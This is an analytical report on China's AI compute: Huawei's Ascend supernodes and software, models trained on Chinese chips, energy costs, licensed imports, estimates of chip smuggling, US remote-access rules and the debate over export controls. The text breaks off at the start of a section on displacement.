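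The controls sped up China's search for domestic substitutes, but progress has been uneven. Chinese toolmakers have advanced least in lithography, the step that holds SMIC back most. They had only 18% of the Chinese lithography market in 2025, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging.

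## Making weaker chips do the work of stronger ones

Huawei's Ascend 950 is rated at about a seventh of the speed of the B300, one of the chips that make up most of Nvidia's 2026 output. China can make up part of that difference by linking more chips into each system, improving the software that runs on them, and using more electricity.

### Linking more chips

A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, and the chips exchange intermediate results throughout the computation. Chips sit idle when their data arrives late, so chipmakers connect groups of chips with very fast links and use a slower network between groups. Nvidia's standard group is the NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. In the Blackwell generation, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second inside the rack but only 100 to other racks, according to Epoch AI.

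Huawei builds much bigger groups, known as supernodes or SuperPoDs. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei, put the loss of bandwidth between eight-chip servers at under 3% in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The system has about 1.8 times the rated 16-bit speed of an NVL72 with B200s, Nvidia's 2024 chips, but uses more than five times as many chips. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs were in place, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

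The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, holds up to 8,192 chips, with 64 in each cabinet. Huawei exhibited a 1,024-chip version in summer 2026, as 陶 (2026) described in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. A full-size system would match about 17 NVL72 racks of B300s in rated 4-bit speed, and its processors alone would fill 128 cabinets. Huawei Cloud planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The Atlas 960, which Epoch AI expects in late 2027, has 15,488 chips in 220 racks and takes up about 2,200 square metres of floor, according to Jin's *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (2026).

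### Why full speed stops short of 8,192 chips

Engineers call a network non-blocking if all the chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they send it to. A simple test is to split the system in half and have every chip in one half send data to the other half.

| System | Chips | Speed per chip (TB/s) | Traffic between halves at full speed (TB/s) | Non-blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
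| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | 32 | Yes |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 77 | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | 4,100 | No |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | 8,500 | No |

CloudMatrix passes the test with two tiers of switches. Each server contains seven switch chips, each of which links to 16 switch chips in the second tier. A second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, one for each of the system's 48 servers, so no port is left for another server. To connect more servers at full speed, Huawei would need switches with more ports or a third tier. A third tier adds switches and optical links for every chip in the system, all of which cost money, draw power and sometimes fail.

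For the Atlas 950, Huawei uses a hierarchy instead. Sixteen cabinets of 64 chips form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. The 1 terabyte per second in the table is therefore the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to calculate the difference.

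Nvidia's customers face a similar problem, since 17 NVL72 racks also have to communicate with each other, at a ninth of the speed inside each rack. Google links 9,216 of its AI chips in a network where the distance between chips matters too. So a hierarchy is workable, but programmers have to arrange the work so that the heaviest traffic stays between nearby chips.

### Which work suits a very large system

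Many recent models are divided into blocks of parameters called "experts", and only a few experts process each word fragment. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts and sends each fragment to 8 of them, so only 37 billion parameters process that fragment.

Zuo and colleagues ran this model on CloudMatrix with one expert on each of 320 dies. Each die then has to read only one expert's parameters from memory, and it can process fragments from many users with each read. The fragments must travel to their experts and back, but each message is very small, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the amount of data a link can carry. A big network of modest links can manage this sort of traffic.

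The system produced 1,943 fragments per second per chip, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds for the next one. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 on Nvidia's H800, which has a higher rated speed than the 910C. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its engineers tested inputs of a fixed length while DeepSeek was serving ordinary customers. Huawei's output also fell to 538 when its engineers required a new fragment every 15 milliseconds. Still, the test is good evidence that 910Cs in a well-designed system can run a model of this kind efficiently.

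Work that moves large blocks of data between distant chips is a worse fit, and training can easily become that kind of work. During training, chips repeatedly collect each layer's parameters and add up their gradients, the corrections each chip calculates for the parameters. China Telecom describes one solution in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its account of training a 285-billion-parameter model on Ascends. Each SuperPoD held a complete copy of the model, so chips collected parameters over its fast internal links and sent only gradients between SuperPoDs.

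This layout also let China Telecom drop pipelining, a common method in which successive groups of chips each handle some of the model's layers. Chips in a pipeline are idle while it fills and empties. With p stages and m batches of data, the idle share is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

For 4 stages and 8 batches, that is 3/11, or about 27%. In a test on 1,024 chips, the new layout cut the time for one training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds.

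More chips also mean more failures. 陶 cites Meta's Llama 3.1 training run on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. If each Ascend failed as often as each H100, a cluster of 32,000 Ascends with the same total speed would stop about 15 times a day.

### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is the software between a developer's program and an Nvidia chip. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. CUDA supplies the compiler that turns the program into chip instructions, and libraries of tuned routines for multiplying matrices, moving data and exchanging results between chips. How well these pieces work together largely determines utilisation. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 fragments per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

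CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, has the same main parts, including an adapter for PyTorch. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to it as almost effortless. But developers complain of bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training programs across. CUDA had a head start of more than ten years, in which a large community of users found and fixed such problems.

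Older Ascend chips were also awkward to program. They applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers, while CUDA programs describe what each of thousands of small threads should do. The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for CUDA's approach, which should make existing programs easier to adapt.

Immature software makes the 910C slower in practice than its specifications suggest. On paper, the chip has 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed, but Blablová and Rahman report that DeepSeek measured about 60% in its tests. The chip therefore loses about a fifth of its speed on top of the hardware gap, and the loss could well be larger in a big cluster.

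CANN could improve the way CUDA did. Leading AI developers push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in its software and its next chip. Chinese developers have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei, because they are short of compute and can't easily buy more. *TeleChat to Xing4* shows the kind of work involved. China Telecom's engineers found that the 910C was strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and short of memory bandwidth, so they gave their model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones. This made training about 10% faster. Two further changes to the training software brought the step time down to 24.5 seconds, at which point the same chips were doing about 49% more work than at the start.

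Some problems become significant only in large clusters. When China Telecom's engineers stopped background tasks from competing for the ordinary processors that feed the Ascend chips, performance improved by 1 to 2% on 512 Ascends and by 5 to 10% on 8,192. Huawei can't learn how to fix such problems unless somebody trains models at that scale.

Huawei has also made it easier for outsiders to contribute. It finished releasing CANN's source code at the end of 2025, and 陶 reports that the project has more than 3,500 monthly active developers. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Epoch AI judges that this cycle of improvement has barely begun. Chinese developers use more domestic chips than before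 but still choose Nvidia when they can.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% is as good as doubling the number of chips, but even perfect software can't raise it above 100%. If a B300 runs at 40% of its rated speed, an Ascend 950 would have to run at 270% of its own to match it.

### Models run and trained on Chinese chips

Training has two main stages. Pre-training, which takes more compute, teaches a model general patterns, and post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) reported in June that Chinese chips were already widely used for inference, but knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on them.

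Price helps to explain the difference. Epoch AI assumes that the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for inference. Training also requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, so one fault can stop them all.

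| Model | Developer | Work on Chinese chips | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 (2024) | iFlytek | All training | Not stated | Press reports |
| Pangu series | Huawei | Training | Several thousand | Developer |
| R2 (2025) | DeepSeek | Failed attempt at training | Not stated | Press reports |
| V4 (2026) | DeepSeek | Post-training, by a Huawei-led team | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Local government |
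| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Meituan | All training and inference | About 50,000 | Developer; chip count from the press |
| Xing 4, 285B (2026) | China Telecom | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Developer |

For years, few Chinese models were trained on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined, released between 2017 and 2024, were trained on Western hardware. Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first trained only on Chinese chips. Huawei trained its own Pangu models on Ascends. The largest that Zuo and colleagues mention, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. But as of mid-2025, each of Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips, while frontier developers were using hundreds of thousands. Blablová and Rahman also describe utilisation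 in large Ascend clusters as historically poor.

DeepSeek's experience is the best-known failure. Epoch AI says the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed this publicly.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, adjusting all of its parameters. But James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the work to a team led by Huawei. Anyone can post-train an open-weight model, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek had moved its own training to Ascends. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, covered the same achievement and still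 concluded that Chinese chips were struggling with training. DeepSeek may now be ready to try again. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's November report of the plan, which cites industry sources.

LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released in mid-2026, is much stronger evidence. Meituan says in the model's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, that it did all of the training and large-scale deployment on "AI ASIC superpods", large systems of specialised AI chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token (a fragment of text). Pre-training used more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days". Meituan never had to go back to an earlier saved version because of a fault, which suggests that its engineers had the reliability problem under control.

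In its statement, Meituan named neither the chip nor the size of the cluster. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the cluster at more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The newsletter xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that this number comes from Chinese press reports, and that outsiders used clues such as the chip's memory size to infer that it was the Ascend 910C.

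If they are right, Meituan's figures allow a rough estimate of utilisation. A standard approximation for the operations needed to train a model is 6 × active parameters × fragments of text:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

An Ascend 910C running at its full rated speed of 752 trillion operations per second performs about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run would take about 155,000 chip-days at perfect utilisation. Meituan's "millions" of accelerator-days implies at least 2 million, which puts utilisation at no more than about 8%, or about 15% if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator. Large runs on Nvidia chips commonly reach 30 to 45%.

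The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the formula ignores the extra arithmetic that long inputs require, and the accelerator-days may include time lost to faults. Even so, Meituan seems to have succeeded partly by using a very large number of chips inefficiently. Few Chinese companies could do the same while Huawei can't meet demand.

China Telecom's run was smaller but is better documented. Its 285-billion-parameter model has 17 billion active parameters, and the company has also released a 29-billion-parameter model trained entirely on Ascends with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. It says it is now training a trillion-parameter model. These two projects are strong evidence that Chinese chips can train large models. The remaining disadvantage is that they need more chips and more engineering to do it.

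### How much more electricity the same work takes

Blablová and Rahman list the power that each chip draws at full load, which is 700 watts for the Ascend 910C and the H100, and 1,000 for the B200. The energy for a training run follows from the chip's speed and its utilisation:

energy = operations × power / (speed × utilisation)

The table applies this to a run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of LongCat-2.0's. The last row uses the higher of the two utilisation estimates above.

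| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Utilisation | Chip-days | Energy (GWh) | Relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 40% | 129,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 40% | 293,000 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 40% | 385,000 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 15% | 1,030,000 | 17.2 | 5.6 |

At equal utilisation, the Ascend 910C needs about twice as much energy as the B200. Poor utilisation matters more than the chip's design, although the last row somewhat overstates the energy because chips draw less power while waiting. The gap will be wider against newer Nvidia chips. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the B200's generation, Blackwell. If that held for this kind of training, the Ascend would need 11 times as much energy as a Rubin chip even at equal utilisation.

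These figures leave out cooling and networking, and Huawei's optical networks use a lot of power. According to TechNode, Huawei says new optical units save more than 550 kilowatts in a 4,096-chip system built around the Ascend 960. That is about 134 watts per chip, nearly a fifth of what a 910C draws.

The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips, so it is unlikely to deter a developer that can't buy Nvidia chips. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the least efficient run in the table uses about $1.4 million of electricity and the most efficient about $250,000. Fifty thousand chips at $20,000 each cost $1 billion.

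China also has enough electricity. If each of the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 drew 700 watts, they would need about 1 gigawatt, or roughly 2 with a generous allowance for cooling, networking and other equipment. Running all year, they would use about 18 terawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of the around 10,000 that China generates annually. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, chips as inefficient as the 910C would need 22 to 33 gigawatts on the same assumptions, or 2 to 3% of current generation.

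A national power surplus doesn't guarantee a grid connection where a company wants to build, and dense systems may need liquid cooling that older data centres lack. Huawei sells an air-cooled system with up to 96 chips for such sites. These are ordinary construction problems that money can solve, but more advanced chips are much harder to buy. Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026, and Chi and Xu report that he named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

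## Foreign chips that still reach China

Chinese developers use domestic chips, but they also buy some foreign chips under licence, get others from smugglers, and rent more in data centres abroad. The controls reduce China's compute only by the amount these channels don't replace.

### Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

China legally imported far more AI chips than it made in 2024. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates of roughly one million Nvidia chips legally delivered that year, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs.

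Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That came to roughly 1.5 million chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Washington relented in the summer of 2025, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

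Much the same happened with the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China. In January 2026, a new rule (BIS, 2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still banned.

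The Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. ByteDance and Tencent may each buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If the other buyers have the same limit, the approvals cover about a million chips, nearly as much compute as all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026.

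Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by the summer of 2026. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland, for example in Hong Kong, to leave domestic chipmakers room to grow.

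AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each brought about 10,000 into the mainland. Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could get limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible.

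Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Even Nvidia had trouble predicting this trade. In August it had told investors to assume no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the quarter to 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in that quarter.

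The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 H200s. For it to buy 600,000, each would have to cost $4,000, which is implausibly cheap. Nvidia may not yet have counted the revenue from some of the stored chips, buyers may have obtained some from other sellers, or the stockpile may be smaller than Reuters' two unnamed sources believe. Nvidia's figure is the safer guide to licensed sales.

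Less powerful chips could matter more. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the card's TPP is below the licensing threshold of 4,800, each card is equivalent to at most 0.3 H100s, and the whole order to at most about 900,000. If the card is only as fast as the H20, the order is equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. Graphics cards generally lack high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other chips, so they would help much more with inference than with training. The companies may not have received many of the cards yet.

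In 2026, Beijing has limited H200 imports more than Washington has. Because China is turning away chips it could buy, the export controls account for only part of its compute shortage. The controls are why Washington offered H200s rather than Blackwells, and they probably also contributed to Beijing's reluctance, since China has lost access to foreign chips before and has good reason not to rely on them again.

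### How many chips smugglers bring in

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so some dealers advertise openly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, and similar to what the American developer xAI had. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two should roughly agree.

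For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips in cases from indictments and press investigations. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

The larger case is a criminal one against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the front company's servers went there.

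The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider founded in 2023. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for chips, mostly Blackwells, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The gap doesn't prove that the chips are in China, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

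Epoch AI then discounts the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, and scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25% of smuggling is detected, partly because the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are about 25% and 33%. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents. The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A rate of 10% would multiply the estimate by 2.5, and a rate of 80% would cut it by more than two-thirds.

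The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 sales. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in that period. After Epoch AI also adjusts for chips that bypass dealers, its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

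Epoch AI gets its final range by averaging random draws from the two estimates, which makes the range narrower than that of either estimate alone. This narrowing is justified only if the two estimates have independent errors. Both rely on some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is likely somewhat greater than the published range.

Two other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward to 2025. All figures in the table are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

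| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| Zakaria | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Zakaria estimates a total of 378,000 chips and Epoch AI estimates 466,000, a smaller gap than between their estimates of computing power. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as H100s. The assumption seems fair, since the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both describe Blackwells reaching China in quantity.

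Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on dealers or journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may not have contained AI chips, but Malaysia is only one route. The customs data make a total in the low hundreds of thousands easy to believe, but they don't help much in choosing between 400,000 and a million.

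It is unclear whether smuggling has grown or shrunk since then, though Epoch AI suggests that the disruption of several large operations may have reduced it. Prices show that chips are scarce either way. According to AsiaOne, by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times as much as a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. Rising demand for AI would push up prices even if smugglers were bringing in as many chips as before, but Chinese companies would hardly pay so much if smuggling could meet their needs.

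### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, unless the customer was on a sanctions list or had a prohibited use in mind. The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Compute becomes significant when the total available to all such customers exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, that works out as

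12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Nvidia's best Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 56,000, so about 214 of them reach the threshold. That is three standard racks.

This is a low limit for training. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months for a run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of Meituan's run for LongCat-2.0. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites are "linked data centres", meaning they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. For inference, 760 H100s are more useful because a developer can serve customers from many separate places. The rule will probably restrict training abroad more than deployment.

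Morrison Foerster describes several features meant to stop companies from sidestepping the licence requirement:

- **Ultimate parent:** What counts is where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore a Chinese customer.
- **Later changes:** A data centre may need a licence if it switches to Chinese customers after buying its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.
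- **Five more countries:** Advanced AI chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must report the transactions.
- **Existing services:** Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that carry on without one risk "future export restrictions".

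The requirement for the five countries targets smuggling as much as renting, since Megaspeed's data centres and the unexplained server trade are both in Malaysia. How well the requirement works will depend partly on how those governments respond.

Controls on renting chips are likely to be harder to enforce than controls on shipping them. A customs officer can count chips in a crate, but only the data centre's operator knows how much computing time each customer uses, and the operator may not know who ultimately owns the customer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "know your customer" scheme or similar, which would require providers to check and record who rents their chips. The November rule gives operators a reason to do this, but the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction.

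The rule also puts Chinese companies in an awkward position, because Beijing has been telling them to keep American chips outside the mainland and Washington now restricts what they can use in other countries. Beijing still lets them use the chips in Hong Kong, but US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there need a licence as well.

### How much of China's compute is home-made

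Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Huawei used enough memory in late 2024 and 2025 for about 760,000 working Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to 600,000 H100s. If that was 80% of domestic production, the domestic total was about 750,000 H100-equivalents. The other 450,000 would be legal imports, about half of them H20s. This estimate leaves out older Chinese chips, so the domestic figure may be somewhat low.

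For 2026, the table uses the earlier estimate of 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese chipmakers. It assumes that 50,000 H200s enter the mainland legally. For these legal imports, the low case counts only the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, and the high case is the reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals. The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, reused as little more than a placeholder.

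| Source | H100-equivalents held at end of 2025 | H100-equivalents added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers | 750,000 | 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 450,000 | 50,000 (20,000–200,000) |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 480,000 (190,000–1.3 million) |
| Total in mainland China | 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) | 1.6 million (1.3–2.6 million) |
| Chinese-made share | 40% (27–50%) | 67% (42–84%) |

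On these figures, Chinese-made chips will supply just over half of the compute in mainland China at the end of 2026, with a range from about a third to two-thirds. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about smuggling, because the table holds Chinese production fixed. The trend is more certain than the exact share, because Huawei is making more chips while Beijing keeps most H200s out. The domestic share should have risen in 2026 unless smuggling grew very quickly.

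The RTX cards could slow that trend. If the whole order arrived in 2026 and the cards were as fast as the H20, the Chinese-made share of that year's additions would fall from 67% to about 53%. Most of the cards seem more likely to arrive in 2027, since Reuters reported the order only in October.

The table omits remote access because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically enter China. If Chinese companies also rented 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026, Chinese-made chips would supply about 46% of their compute instead of 53%. With a million, the share would be about 41%. The November rule should reduce rented compute from February 2027, but BIS can still grant licences, and smaller data centres can stay below the threshold.

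China is far behind in AI compute even with all the smuggled chips. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the 1.9 million in mainland China were 8–9%. The high estimate of smuggling would raise that share to about 13%. Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls considerably but is far from cancelling them.

Many of Huawei's "Chinese-made" chips contain foreign memory or dies from TSMC. Huawei's 2026 chips with memory that is probably Chinese add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 30% of the compute added in mainland China that year. Including chips from other Chinese chipmakers would raise that share to up to 45%, if they also used only Chinese memory.

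## Whether selling chips slows the domestic stack

A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip might otherwise have ordered one from Huawei. Some critics of the controls conclude that refusing sales leaves China with less compute now but more later, because Chinese chipmakers gain a protected market. Supporters answer that these chipmakers already sell everything they can make, so foreign chips add to China's total compute.

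### The case that controls strengthen Huawei

When Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company, Huawei gets the order and can spend the revenue on better chips. Its engineers also learn from the faults that large customers find, and developers who have moved their programs to Huawei's software have less reason to move back. Castro (2026) writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that everyone forced off American platforms becomes "a customer helping finance competing ecosystems". Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations.

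ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that moving from Nvidia's software to Huawei's causes expensive delays, so developers who have done it once may not want to do it again. ITIF therefore saw Chinese demand for the H200 as a chance to "keep China on the hook". John Villasenor's *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025) puts more weight on Huawei's investment. He expects that a shortage of American chips would enlarge Huawei's market and lead it to invest more, so he would sell China highly capable chips but keep back the best ones.

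Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that a ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the H200 approval was meant to get Chinese companies "hooked" on weaker Nvidia chips so that they wouldn't develop their own.

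Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, agrees that American pressure helped his company. In a New York Times interview published on 26 November 2026, he asked reporters to "pass on our thanks" to Trump and said that after the crackdown Huawei became "a company of our own country". *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) adds that Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at their headquarters the Trump Corridor. One of Huawei's rotating chairmen had also publicly given thanks for the sanctions by June, according to *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs* (ITIF, 2026).

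Huang and Ren both have a commercial interest in people believing that the controls have failed. Ren was also talking about more than chip sales. Selling H200s to Alibaba wouldn't restore Huawei's access to TSMC, so it would remove only part of the pressure he describes.

ITIF doesn't want to remove all of that pressure either. The think tank's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* supports the limits on chipmaking machines, which it considers far more effective than restricting chips: "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to sell finished chips while continuing to withhold the machines.

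### The reply

McGuire and IFP argue that manufacturing bottlenecks already keep Huawei from filling its existing orders, so losing some of them to Nvidia wouldn't leave its factories idle. IFP therefore expects American sales to add to China's total compute. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, agree that H200s would help Chinese developers make up for their compute shortage in the short term.

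IFP also argues that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, by requiring purchases of them and limiting foreign chips in critical infrastructure. If American chips were sold to China, Chinese chipmakers would still keep their customers and subsidies, and Chinese developers would have American chips as well.

This reply is strong for the first year or two, when output depends on existing factories and memory lines. It is weaker over a longer period, because companies decide how many to build based partly on expected sales. Foreign competition could therefore discourage investment in capacity for 2030 even if supply is short this year.

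### Three million H200s

The two sides disagree about the size of displacement, the last term in a simple formula:

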